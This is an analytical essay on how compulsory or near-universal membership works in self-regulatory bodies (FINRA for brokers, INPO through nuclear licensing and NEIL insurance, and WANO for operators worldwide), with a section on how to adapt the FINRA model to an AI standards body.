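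The SEC had the better argument on authority, but the evidence that the exempt firms behaved worse is weak. FINRA told the SEC that non-members were possible targets in 5% of its market investigations in 2020 and 2021. That is close to their share of off-exchange stock trading in 2022 and 2023, though the two figures cover different markets and years. The case for the change rested on who could act when something went wrong, so it did not depend on these firms being unusually dangerous.

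Under the amended rule, an exchange member without customers can stay outside FINRA if it trades only on exchanges to which it belongs, with two narrow exceptions. An exchange may send the firm's order elsewhere to comply with rules that protect better prices, and the firm may trade elsewhere to complete the share part of a combined order for shares and options.

FINRA made joining easier for the affected firms by offering a short-form application. The law firm Katten noted that eligible applicants paid half the usual fee and skipped the interview. They had to apply by 9 May 2024 and couldn't use the process to expand their business. FINRA also dropped its trading fee for a proprietary firm's trades on exchanges where the firm was a member. The firms had little choice about joining by then, but these concessions addressed part of their complaint about duplicate costs.

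The exemption may soon shrink again. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a June proposal, would repeal the main price-protection rule for shares and remove the exemption for orders that exchanges route to comply with it. The equivalent exemption for options would remain. The SEC estimates that the change to Rule 15b9-1 would significantly affect no more than three small firms.

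Redefining "dealer" could bring a larger change, because only firms that have to register are required to join FINRA. In February 2024 the SEC adopted rules that would have made more trading firms register as dealers. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* reports that a federal court in Texas struck them down that November, holding that a dealer must have customers. The SEC now plans a narrower definition.

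By that reasoning, some proprietary firms could argue that they aren't dealers and have no obligations to FINRA. Many would still want to register, because only registered brokers and dealers can be members of a stock exchange. But the ruling shows that a court can shrink the membership of a compulsory body without changing the rule that compels firms to join.

### Foreign brokers and other businesses outside FINRA

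A foreign broker that seeks business from US investors must ordinarily register with the SEC and join FINRA. Rule 15a-6, which the SEC adopted in 1989, lets it approach US institutions, such as banks, insurers and pension funds, without doing either if a registered US broker acts as intermediary.

The US broker carries out the trades, sends the confirmations, keeps the records and safeguards the money and securities it handles. It must also check the disciplinary history of the foreign staff who deal with US clients, and get their consent to be served US legal papers through it. The rule requires one of the broker's own staff to take part in calls with smaller institutions, though SEC staff have loosened this over the years. The foreign firm must agree to give the SEC information and testimony on request, as far as its home country's law allows.

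FINRA thus has no direct authority over the foreign firm, but it can discipline the US member that handles the trades. The US broker acts as a gatekeeper and risks its own membership. The arrangement suits clients who can judge a foreign broker for themselves, and a foreign firm can't use it to solicit ordinary savers. The rule also has separate, looser exemptions, including one for a US client who contacts a foreign broker unprompted.

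Several businesses close to broking are outside FINRA for other reasons:

| Business | Why it can stay outside | Main supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Investment advisers | A separate law covers paid advice and requires no self-regulatory body | SEC or state regulators |
| Banks | The Exchange Act excludes much of their securities business from its definitions | Banking regulators |
| Brokers that work within one state | They don't have to register with the SEC | State regulators |
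| Brokers that trade only on their own exchanges | Section 15(b)(8) accepts exchange membership instead | The exchanges and the SEC |
| Futures brokers | Commodities law covers most of their business | Commodity Futures Trading Commission and National Futures Association |

Investment advisers are the most important group here because their work overlaps heavily with brokers' work. FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) reports that 639,723 people had a FINRA registration at the end of 2025. More than half of them, 331,802, were also registered as advisers. Another 94,562 people were registered only as advisers, so FINRA had no authority over them. A broker who dislikes FINRA's supervision can avoid it by giving up commissions on securities sales and earning advisory fees instead. A House bill in 2012 would have placed many advisers under a self-regulatory organization, but it died in committee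 after advisers objected.

"Finders", who introduce investors to companies that want to raise money, are a smaller group whose status is disputed. A finder who counts as a broker must register and join FINRA. The SEC proposed a partial exemption in 2020 and never completed it, but Sidley notes that finders are back on the agenda for 2026.

FINRA reaches even the smallest firms within its jurisdiction. In 2025 it had 3,184 member firms, 2,832 of them small, which FINRA defines as having no more than 150 registered representatives. The median member had 12. Firms with at least 500 employed about 83% of all representatives. A voluntary club might have signed up the large firms and left out most of the others, as the chemical industry's programme did.

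However, compulsory membership may be hard on small firms. FINRA's membership fell by about 6% between 2021 and 2025, and small firms accounted for most of the drop. FINRA lists regulatory costs among the likely causes, along with competition, technology and owners without successors, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The number of registered representatives rose by about 5% over the same period, so the work seems to be moving to larger firms.

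### How to copy the procedure

Demis Hassabis's proposal is one of several for an AI standards body modelled on FINRA. To copy FINRA's compulsory membership, a legislator would first have to define the activity that requires it. The Exchange Act defines a broker as anyone in the business of trading securities for others, rather than listing companies, so a brokerage founded next year will need to join without any change in the law. An AI law could similarly apply to anyone who offers the public a model above a certain level of capability. The disputes over finders and dealers suggest that firms near the edge of the definition will challenge its wording in court, and Congress should expect to revise it.

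The law would then have to forbid non-members from doing the activity. Congress did this for brokers in 1983 by adding a condition to a registration they had needed since the 1930s. US AI developers need no comparable federal registration, so Congress would have to create one and have an agency grant it and hear appeals. Requiring FINRA's members to accept rules that their competitors help write is easier to defend because the SEC can cancel a rule or order a firm's admission.

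Firms that refuse to join must either be regulated directly by a government agency or be barred from the business. A programme like SECO is useful at the start, when outsiders can plausibly say that their rivals control the body. Cohere, for example, might accept a government examiner more readily than a committee of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But the agency needs enough money and skilled staff to be as strict as the body, or the riskiest firms will choose the agency. Fees from non-members could cover much of the cost. Once the body has a record of treating smaller firms fairly, the case for requiring membership becomes stronger, and Congress could set a date in the original law for deciding whether to require it.

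Exemptions need a limit that still works after the industry has changed. Rule 15b9-1 capped one kind of income at $1,000 and left another unlimited, and nine years passed between the SEC's first proposal to fix it and the deadline for firms to comply. A better exemption would lapse automatically once exempt firms accounted for, say, 1% of the activity, unless the regulator publicly renewed it. The firms would have to report their share of the activity, even while exempt from everything else. The threshold should also apply to each firm separately, since a single trading firm did more than half of the off-exchange share trading that the exemption had left outside FINRA.

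## How licences and insurance brought nuclear plants into INPO

Insurance helps explain why every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO even though no statute requires it. A reactor needs a federal licence, the licence requires insurance, and the only company that sells this insurance expects its customers to be INPO members. A utility that left INPO could therefore lose its insurance and then its right to run the plant. But most utilities joined before these rules existed, so insurance can't be the whole explanation.

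### From the licence to INPO

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, requires operators to insure their own sites so that they can afford to stabilise a damaged reactor and clean up after an accident (10 CFR 50.54(w)). According to a notice in the Federal Register (2016), an operator needs $1.06 billion of cover or as much as private insurers generally offer, whichever is less. The NRC can grant exemptions for closed reactors. The notice dealt with a request from the owner of Crystal River 3, a closed reactor in Florida, to cut its cover to $50 million.

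The rule doesn't name an insurer, but NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a factsheet from July 2025, lists Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) as the only provider of this cover. NEIL is a mutual insurer, so the companies it insures also own it. An operator can go without insurance if it proves it has equivalent protection of its own, but few would want to set aside a billion dollars for this purpose.

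The link to INPO is in the terms of NEIL's policies. In *Nuclear Insurance Protection*, Hyde (2007) sent the NRC the policies of the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant. The main policy ends automatically if INPO suspends or cancels the membership of the insured company or the plant's operator and the insured company fails to tell NEIL within five business days.

A plant that reports its expulsion on time therefore keeps its cover unless NEIL's board decides to cancel the policy, which it can do to any policy on 60 days' notice. The clause doesn't mention a utility that chooses to leave INPO, although the board could cancel that policy too. A plant that INPO puts in its lowest performance category must tell NEIL within seven days and pay a higher premium.

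The South Texas plant had $2.75 billion of NEIL cover, more than two and a half times what the NRC required. Its owners evidently wanted the insurance for its own sake, so NEIL had some influence over them apart from the licence requirement.

INPO also accredits the programmes in which plants train their operators and maintenance staff. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said the NRC had in effect delegated some of its authority over this training to INPO. A plant that left INPO would have to show the NRC directly that its training was good enough. This would be a nuisance, but it probably wouldn't stop a determined utility from leaving.

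INPO's first chairman, William Lee of Duke Power, had hoped for something like this from the start. At a public meeting in March 1980, recorded in the NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), he compared INPO's future standards to the engineering code for pressure vessels, which the NRC already accepted as proof that a component was sound. The NRC's chairman, John Ahearne, replied that the agency had to do its own checks until it formally concluded that another mechanism met the law's requirements.

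### Paying for other operators' accidents

NEIL's members pay for one another's losses. In 2006 the South Texas plant's main policy cost $1,963,000 a year for $500 million of cover. If accidents at any members' plants left NEIL short of money, its board could demand up to ten times that premium, or $19.63 million, from South Texas. South Texas would owe the money even if NEIL had cancelled its policy, and NEIL could demand it up to six years after the policy year ended. A utility couldn't avoid the bill by leaving NEIL after another plant's accident.

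The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does the same for harm to the public. A plant's owner first buys $500 million of liability insurance for each site from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of 21 insurance companies. If claims exceed $500 million, all the operators in the scheme share the excess equally by reactor, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer can provide about $15 billion.

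Suppose an accident leads to $5 billion of claims. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and the remaining $4.5 billion comes to about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would pay roughly $470 million for an accident at another company's plant, however well it ran its own.

An operator that can't pay may lose its licence. Under the text of the act on OpenJurist, if the NRC guarantees an operator's payment, it can demand a claim on the plant and its revenue in return. It can also make the operator agree in advance to the automatic loss of its licence.

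Price-Anderson doesn't require anyone to join INPO, but it gives each operator a reason to want strict inspections of the others. Devanney, a blogger and critic of US nuclear regulation, thinks this is why INPO exists. He says the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 made utilities realise that the act had turned them into one another's insurers.

This probably overstates the act's importance in 1979. According to the NRC factsheet, insurers had $140 million available for Three Mile Island and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so other operators never had to contribute. The amount at stake has also grown since then. An operator could now owe more than twice the $75.5 million per reactor that was the maximum when the NRC (1997) described the scheme in a proposed rule.

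### Which came first, the members or the insurance

INPO's organisers had the insurance condition in mind before INPO existed. In June 1979, three months after Three Mile Island, four industry associations announced plans for an institute that would set "benchmarks for excellence". Its organisers met NRC staff on 17 August. *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives* (Mattson, 1979) reported that financial specialists were exploring a mutual insurance plan and that utilities would probably have to participate in INPO to join it. The organisers still had to convince 250 utility chief executives that INPO would be useful, and planned regional meetings to do so.

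Most eligible utilities joined INPO quickly. INPO's *our history* gives December 1979 as the date of its formal founding. By 11 March 1980, according to the NRC transcript, 54 of about 64 eligible utilities had paid their first fees. Others had promised by telephone to pay, and none had refused.

NEIL hadn't sold any policies by then. Its founders hoped to begin in May or June 1980, and they didn't plan to require INPO membership at first because their lawyers worried about antitrust law. This surprised the commissioners. Victor Gilinsky had thought INPO's inspections existed largely to decide who could get insurance. An INPO representative explained that INPO came first and the insurance tie second.

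NEIL's first product paid for replacement electricity while a damaged reactor was out of service. A utility would receive nothing for the first six months, then $2 million a week for a year and $1 million a week for another year, or about $156 million in all. Plants didn't need this insurance for their licences, either, and INPO expected some of its members not to buy it.

In March 1982 the NRC made on-site property insurance compulsory, despite objections in the public comments. NEIL linked its cover to INPO sometime after the 1980 meeting, and its policies included the condition by October 2006.

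| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1979 | Accident at Three Mile Island |
| June 1979 | Industry associations announce plans for an institute |
| August 1979 | Organisers expect to make INPO participation a condition of a planned mutual insurance scheme |
| December 1979 | Formal founding of INPO |
| March 1980 | 54 of about 64 eligible utilities have paid and none has refused |
| May or June 1980 | Planned start of NEIL's cover, with no INPO condition at first |
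| March 1982 | NRC makes on-site property insurance compulsory |
| Between March 1980 and October 2006 | NEIL links its cover to INPO membership |

Insurance therefore didn't force most utilities to join. The prospect of an insurance condition may have helped, since the organisers had been discussing it for months, but other pressures were more immediate. President Carter had called on the industry in December 1979 to set safety standards and monitor compliance. Lee told the commissioners that utilities now understood how much they depended on one another for safety and the future of nuclear power. He wasn't worried about the exact size of the "stick", partly because a utility that ignored INPO's advice could find it harder to raise money.

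Joining was also cheap. INPO's budget for 1980 was $11 million, which it divided among its members by points. A utility was charged one point for joining, one for each site and half a point for each reactor. Each point cost about $39,000, so a utility with two reactors on one site paid about $117,000. NEIL's replacement-power insurance for the same two reactors would have cost an estimated $3.4 million a year.

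INPO couldn't yet ask much of its members. In March 1980 it had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities, and had carried out one pilot evaluation. Its president, Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, planned six inspection teams of six to eight people, including one or two on loan from other utilities. Each team would spend one or two weeks at a plant, but INPO hadn't yet written the benchmarks the teams would use. Utilities therefore committed themselves while the accident was still recent and before they knew how demanding membership would become.

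In terms of the joining condition, the expected loss from another accident was large in 1980 and the cost of membership was low. Both have probably changed. Few of today's managers worked in the industry during Three Mile Island, and membership costs more. Devanney says a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability premium, which averaged $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the NRC.

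A utility deciding today whether to join INPO for the first time might hesitate, and the risk of losing its insurance would then matter. So it is more plausible that utilities joined out of fear and that insurance then kept them in. This is hard to prove, because every utility with a nuclear plant is still a member and nobody has seen how NEIL would treat one that left.

Many plants would probably stay in INPO even without the insurance condition. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. If membership prevents one such shutdown every few years, it pays for itself. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Responsible Care offered chemical companies no comparable saving from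 cutting pollution.

### The reactor startups outside INPO

INPO now faces a new group of outsiders. Dozens of companies want to build reactors in the US, and most have never built one. The Energy Department is helping some of them through a pilot programme, which aimed to have new reactors sustaining a nuclear reaction by 4 July 2026. In April, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in the pilot was taking part in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

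| Company | Position on INPO in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Natura Resources | In the supplier programme |
| Oklo | Hoped to join the supplier programme as early as 2026 |
| Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission, Last Energy | Called joining possible but made no commitment |
| Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy | Replied without saying whether they would join |
| Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics | Did not reply |

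INPO's *Learn About Us* distinguishes its members, which are utilities that operate commercial nuclear plants, from suppliers such as reactor manufacturers and engineering firms, which INPO "serves". A company that only designs reactors has no plant for INPO to evaluate. Traditionally this did little harm, because the designer sold its reactor to a utility that was already a member.

However, many startups plan to own and run their reactors themselves. That will make them operators, so taking part as a supplier will not be enough. NEIL's clause, for example, refers to the INPO membership of the insured company or the operator. The other eight companies have no plants for INPO to inspect yet, so the figure of one in nine is an early sign of how they might behave when they do.

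The startups have several reasons for staying out. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework before the NRC had decided how it would oversee commercial microreactors. He also thought adapting INPO's methods to small reactors raised questions, but said Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. Morris said newcomers tend to regard membership as more red tape because they haven't seen how it can save money.

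Aalo's objection is reasonable. INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors, as Place concedes, and a full inspection may be excessive for a reactor one hundredth the size. INPO recognised a version of this problem in 1980, when its fee formula gave special treatment to plants of 100 megawatts or less. But a startup can adopt the best practices it likes and ignore the rest, and nobody from outside checks the result.

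Place replied that INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. With the 11 already in the supplier programme, these made up most of the leading companies in the field. INPO has also set up a committee that lets newcomers influence how it works. Place accepted that INPO hadn't yet spoken to some of the pilot companies. He warned that the whole industry would be at risk if it didn't come together. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, for instance, halted a hoped-for revival of nuclear power in the US.

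INPO has since made some progress. TerraPower, which was already in the supplier programme, announced on 21 July 2026 that INPO had accepted it as a member. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that both organisations welcomed it as the first such company to join, so none of the nine pilot companies, which don't include TerraPower, had become a full member before then.

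The gap matters more because the NRC is reducing its own inspections. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the cuts by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive" than anything the NRC does. Nieh knows INPO firsthand, having worked there on loan from a utility before returning to the NRC. But his argument applies only to plants that INPO inspects. If the NRC inspects new operators less often because the older ones have INPO, the new operators could end up with less supervision from both the NRC and INPO.

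### Why pilot reactors escape the chain

Pilot reactors are not subject to the licence and insurance requirements as long as the Energy Department alone authorises them. The on-site insurance rule is a condition of an NRC licence. The NRC's liability rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, apply to companies that hold or have applied for one of its reactor licences. A company with only the Energy Department's authorisation therefore does not have to buy NEIL's cover or meet NEIL's conditions.

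Under Price-Anderson's separate rules for the Energy Department's contractors, the government covers claims from the public. If the pilot companies qualify, taxpayers would pay for an accident and other operators would have no direct financial stake in preventing it. The department could make up for this by making participation in INPO a condition of its agreements with the companies. It evidently hadn't done so by April 2026, when eight of the nine were not even in the supplier programme.

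A company generally needs an NRC licence once it wants to sell electricity commercially. It then comes under the insurance rules, but these may be much weaker for a small reactor than for a conventional plant.

One reason is that the required cover may be smaller. In 2026 the NRC introduced new licensing rules, Part 53. eCFR's *Insurance required to stabilize and decontaminate plant following an accident* lets a plant licensed under these rules insure for either $1.06 billion or an amount based on its own estimated clean-up costs. The plant can also show that it has equivalent protection. Suppose a startup convinces the NRC that cleaning up after the worst accident at its microreactor would cost $30 million. It might buy that much cover from an ordinary insurer, or set the money aside, and never deal with NEIL.

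The lower insurance requirement is fair to a company whose reactor can do less damage. It would be wasteful to make a microreactor's owner carry a billion dollars of insurance just to bring the company into INPO. But the lower requirement can be much less useful for recruiting members.

Small reactors may also be exempt from the shared payments under Price-Anderson. According to the NRC's 1997 description, the second layer counts only reactors with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts. An operator whose reactors are all smaller doesn't have to pay for accidents at other companies' plants, so it has less reason to care how those companies run them.

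An accident at a small reactor could still turn the public against all reactors, and the established utilities would have far more to lose than the startup that ran it. These utilities therefore have good reason to make INPO membership cheaper and simpler for small operators, even if this means subsidising them.

Insurers could still recruit some startups without a rule. Camacho reports that INPO's standards are a key reference for insurers deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Devanney recalls a manager at a university research reactor, outside INPO, who worried far more about the insurance inspectors than about the NRC's. An insurer can thus inspect effectively by itself if the operator needs its policy.

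### What the chain needs

An insurance condition is strongest when every operator needs a licence and the licence requires insurance. If no licence were required, a plant that lost its cover could keep running at its owners' risk. The pilot programme shows that a second route to authorisation weakens the condition, though nobody designed the programme to do that.

For insurance to bind plants to INPO, there must also be few insurers. If ten companies competed to insure reactors, one would probably offer cover without requiring INPO membership, and the plants that expected to do badly in an inspection would buy from it. Because NEIL is the sole provider, those plants can't buy cover elsewhere.

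However, a single insurer owned by the established firms could help them keep competitors out. This was presumably one of the antitrust concerns that delayed NEIL's condition in 1980. Devanney argues that the big utilities control INPO and have little desire for new rivals. He would have inspectors report to insurers instead, and let plants choose, as shipowners do, among competing inspection firms that the insurers accept. This would give newcomers an alternative to their rivals' inspectors. But inspection firms that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, so the scheme would depend on how carefully the insurers chose which firms to accept.

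Insurers need to know roughly how much they could lose. NEIL's first policy paid a fixed amount per week for two years, and its later policies have an upper limit. Price-Anderson caps the payments each operator owes. Engineers can also estimate the cost of cleaning up a damaged reactor. Insurers usually exclude risks whose losses they can neither estimate nor cap, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use insurance to discipline AI labs.

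Finally, the operators must pay for one another's accidents. An ordinary insurer's shareholders bear its losses, so its customers have little interest in how other customers behave. NEIL's members face a bill of up to ten years' premiums if another member has a disaster. One of INPO's representatives told the NRC in 1980 that, as a member of the insurance company, he wanted to be "sure that my colleagues are just as good as I am". A utility in this position is more likely to support strict inspections, even though it has to undergo them too.

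INPO's founders signed up most of the industry within a year of the accident, at a low price, before they had all of this in place. They settled the insurance condition later. If they had waited for the lawyers to approve that condition, the fear might have faded before they asked utilities to join.

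## How WANO reached nuclear operators abroad after Chernobyl

Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant belongs to WANO, including those in Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Iran, although no law or insurer makes them join. WANO recruited its members much as INPO did, soon after an accident and before it asked much of them. Getting all of them to accept regular inspections took another two decades.

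### From Chernobyl to the Moscow meeting

The Cold War had kept Soviet and Western operators largely apart before the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. According to a timeline in NEI Magazine's *Building on the past*, an interview with a former WANO chief executive, nuclear companies and agencies then spent more than a year discussing how to share safety information. In October 1987 utility executives met in Paris and set up a committee to plan a worldwide association. The committee first met in London that December, under Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's main electricity company, and chose WANO's name. A draft charter followed in 1988.

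The most candid account of WANO's early years comes from Zack Pate, who ran INPO and then chaired WANO from 1997 to 2002. NRC's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002) is the transcript of a briefing he gave US regulators shortly before he retired. Pate recalled that top executives from 29 countries came to the Paris meeting and that virtually all of them agreed that an international safety organisation was needed. WANO held its inaugural meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989, and 144 companies signed the charter that year.

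The charter committed each company to support WANO's mission and to provide information as well as receive it, but it didn't require any company to let inspectors into a plant.

WANO opened regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with a small coordinating office in London. Each centre had its own board and sent three people to the main governing board. Members mostly joined the nearest centre, but they could choose one with expertise in their type of reactor, or join two. Romania chose Atlanta because its reactor was a Canadian design. India and Pakistan each belonged to both Atlanta and Tokyo.

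Pate thought the regional structure had been invaluable in overcoming language and cultural barriers. It probably also made joining easier politically, because a Soviet plant dealt mainly with an office in Moscow. American utilities hardly had to change anything, because the Atlanta centre shared a building with INPO and US plants took part in WANO mostly through INPO's programmes.

WANO promised its members strict confidentiality. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* reports that this confidentiality covers all of WANO's programmes, because WANO believes operators would otherwise be less honest with one another. A member may show its own results to its national regulator, and Pate thought that many did, perhaps most.

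One of WANO's first projects was a series of exchange visits. According to World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, staff from every nuclear plant in the Soviet Union visited plants in the West within two years, and Western staff visited every Soviet plant. Many of the plants formed lasting partnerships. The visits gave Soviet operators an immediate benefit from joining, and because they went both ways, neither side had to accept being only the student.

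From 1990 WANO also collected performance data, such as how often each reactor lost output unexpectedly, and shared the results among members. Pate found this "highly motivational". Managers wanted to know how they ranked, and those near the bottom sought advice from better plants without prompting from WANO. On WANO's combined index, the lowest quarter of reactors rose from 42.5 points in 1990 to 78.9 in 2001.

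That is a large improvement, but it is hard to say how much of it WANO caused. Every nuclear operator was a member, so researchers had no outside group for comparison, as they did when studying chemical companies and Responsible Care. Operators also had their own commercial reasons to keep reactors running.

### Two decades of voluntary reviews

WANO did not offer peer reviews at first. The Paks plant in Hungary hosted the first in February 1992. It was one of eight pilots, two in each region. The hosts spoke well of the experience at WANO's general meetings, which slowly persuaded other members, and reviews became a regular programme in about 1995.

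Pate described a typical team, which had reviewed the Soviet-designed Loviisa plant in Finland. About nine of its 16 or so members came from the Moscow centre's region, four or five from elsewhere in Europe, two from the Atlanta centre and one from Tokyo. They worked in Russian and wrote their final report in English. Pate said perhaps half the benefit of a review came from the plant's preparations before the team arrived. The reviewers also took new ideas home.

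A 2003 review at the South Ukraine plant shows how this worked. WANO (2003) reports that a deputy chief engineer from the plant had joined a review in Russia that May and told colleagues what to expect from their own. The plant's managers were confident about their fire protection, but the visiting team found significant room for improvement.

Reviews were still voluntary in 2002. Members could also choose whether to receive an overall rating, and operators in only about a quarter of the countries asked for one. WANO nevertheless set targets for how many plants it would review:

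| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| February 1992 | First pilot review, at Paks |
| 2000 | Reviews complete at 62% of plants, against a goal of half |
| May 2002 | Reviews complete or scheduled at 93% of plants |
| 2005 | Target date for reviewing every plant once, and every six years after that |
| February 2010 | WANO announces that every commercial plant has had a review |
| August 2011 | 21 stations have gone more than six years without one |

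WANO therefore reached its 2005 target more than four years late. George Felgate, then WANO's managing director, reported in *Post-Fukushima WANO* (2011) that some of the 21 overdue stations had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. He also counted about 30 "silent units", reactors whose operators never reported incidents to other members, although the goal was one report per reactor each year.

Some of the delay came from WANO's limited capacity. The world had about 200 nuclear stations, so reviewing each one every six years would have taken about 33 reviews a year. WANO carried out fewer than 20 a year until 2003 and about 30 a year over the following decade. Even if every operator had been willing, some stations would have had to wait. But a shortage of reviewers doesn't explain the units that reported nothing, since their operators only had to send in a report.

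### Fukushima's operator was a member

In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), belonged to WANO, and Tepco's chairman had been WANO's president in the early 1990s. Every commercial plant had hosted a WANO review by 2010, so Fukushima Daiichi must have had at least one.

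WANO's reviewers looked at how people ran a plant and largely ignored its design and location. It wasn't their job to ask whether Fukushima's sea wall was high enough. Pate had told the NRC in 2002 that reviews took "only a minimal look" at the conditions a plant was built to withstand and that they should do more. A month after the Fukushima accident, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011), WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, said the industry had been overconfident and had not applied the lessons of earlier disasters to reactor design.

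The industry had received warnings about natural hazards. Felgate listed a flood at Blayais in France in 1999, a tsunami at Madras in India in 2004, and an earthquake in 2007 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another Tepco plant. He also calculated that 62% of the most important events at nuclear plants in 2010 were directly related to problems operators already knew about. WANO distributed lessons well, but it couldn't make members apply them.

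According to the blog nf2045 (2012), the trade publication Nucleonics Week reported that Vladimir Asmolov, then WANO's president, said several missions by WANO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had identified weaknesses in the Japanese system. WANO's reviews are confidential, so outsiders can't check what its teams told Tepco or what Tepco did about it.

In his 2011 talk, Felgate asked an audience of young nuclear professionals whether WANO had failed. World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* quotes WANO's official answer from that October, which was that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but had revealed gaps in its work. That judgment was lenient, because WANO had chosen what its reviews would cover and Pate had described the main gap nine years earlier.

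Even active members had serious failures. Paks, the first plant to host a review, damaged 30 fuel assemblies in a cleaning tank in April 2003. NEI Magazine's *Good is not good enough* describes the plant's managers as active and conscientious members of WANO. At WANO's general meeting that year, the chairman of the Paris centre read out a list of recent incidents that also included severe corrosion at Davis-Besse in the US and falsified data at Tepco. A manager from Davis-Besse's owner admitted that years of good results had made its staff arrogant and that they had ignored other plants' information about the kind of damage that led to the corrosion.

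Tepco had falsified inspection records, not the performance data it sent to WANO. But the falsification came to light just months after Pate had assured the NRC that WANO knew of no member that had deliberately misreported its data. WANO depended heavily on members' honesty, and it now knew that one of its largest members had deceived its own regulator.

The same problem arose in South Korea after Fukushima. Felgate (2012), in *Post-Fukushima WANO*, described how the Kori 1 reactor lost all its AC power for 12 minutes in February 2012. The station manager hid this from the regulator and the company's head office. Less than four months before the power loss, WANO's members had approved post-Fukushima reforms drawn up by a commission that included an executive of the same company.

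### Compulsory reviews after 2011

Six days after the tsunami, WANO asked its members to check whether they could cope with a similar disaster. Within two months it had detailed answers from every nuclear plant in the world except Tepco's two Fukushima plants. The most common problem, reported 218 times, was that equipment needed after an earthquake had no seismic rating. Evidently, even operators that had never filed a routine incident report could respond quickly when frightened.

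In October 2011, WANO's members voted unanimously for reviews every four years instead of six, with a follow-up visit in between. They agreed that reviewers would also examine emergency planning and the storage of used fuel. Each company's head office would have its own review, and each plant would get a rating.

The World Nuclear Association reports that members that didn't comply would face sanctions, but it doesn't specify which ones. Until then, WANO had relied on further visits, special reports and, as a last resort, a confrontation with the company's board. The World Nuclear Association considers INPO's sanctions stronger because INPO works with a single regulator and legal system.

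By 2013 WANO's reviews were mandatory, according to Dalrymple, who interviewed its new leaders that year. They had been voluntary for about 19 years. WANO's chairman, Jacques Regaldo, said there were no silent units left. WANO was also expanding from 170 staff to nearly 400, which it needed to review 200 stations every four years, or 50 a year. It has since allowed reviews by other organisations to count if they meet its standards.

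The reforms still left the design of a plant to its owner and regulator. Reviewers now check how well a plant manages the features that keep its reactor safe, but Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) notes that WANO doesn't evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it. A team at Fukushima today could ask whether staff were maintaining the flood defences, but it couldn't tell Tepco to build a higher wall.

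That job belongs to national regulators, and Pate told the NRC that some of them lacked independence or authority. WANO's reviews are least able to make up for a weak regulator on the questions that its teams don't review.

The ratings also remain confidential. Asmolov argued in 2012 that WANO should publish its reviews, but Regaldo refused. "People say things differently when they know what they say is public," he told Dalrymple. WANO wouldn't even publish the results of a review of its own offices. Regaldo was probably right that operators would be more guarded if reviews were published, but because of the policy, outsiders can't judge whether mandatory reviews work better than voluntary ones.

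### The riskiest Soviet-designed reactors

The Soviet reactors that most worried Western governments were the RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, and the oldest pressurised-water design, which had no full containment building to trap radioactive material in an accident. Making these reactors safer required expensive equipment, and some were probably not worth saving. WANO could neither pay for the equipment nor order a plant to close.

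WANO's most forceful intervention was at Chernobyl itself, where Unit 3 was still running in the late 1990s. Early in Pate's time as chairman, a review team found what he called "really troublesome situations" there. WANO's board made an exception to its confidentiality policy by asking the operator to send a summary of the team's report to the IAEA and by informing safety officials from the G7 countries. Vice President Al Gore then wrote to Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, to encourage improvements.

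The episode shows that WANO could help by alerting people with more power than it had. But Unit 3's closure in December 2000 had other causes. In 1995, more than a year before Pate became WANO's chairman, Ukraine had promised the G7 and the European Commission that it would close Chernobyl by 2000 in return for financial help.

Western governments also paid for improvements elsewhere. In 1993 the G7 set up a fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development that bought safety equipment for Soviet-designed plants and pressed their owners to close the oldest reactors. Money alone didn't always get them closed. Bulgaria accepted a grant that year but kept its four oldest reactors running into the 2000s.

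The prospect of joining the European Union was more effective. Lithuania agreed to shut both of its RBMKs as a condition of membership. Slovakia gave up two of its oldest pressurised-water reactors, and Bulgaria finally gave up its four oldest. All eight reactors closed between 2002 and 2009, and the EU helped pay for dismantling them.

Operators in all three countries belonged to WANO, but so did those in Russia and Armenia, which were not about to join the EU. Russia still runs several RBMKs. Armenia kept its one working reactor despite European pressure to close it. Pate had visited the plant and learned that the country had brownouts whenever the reactor stopped. The chance to join the EU, rather than WANO membership, largely explains why some of these countries closed reactors and others didn't.

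WANO probably deserves more credit for improving how operators ran the reactors that stayed open. Pate told the NRC he had seen real progress in Russia's safety culture, but he also said he had many friends in the Russian nuclear industry, so he wasn't a neutral judge. The same plants were receiving Western equipment and advice at the time, and nobody has convincingly separated WANO's contribution from the rest.

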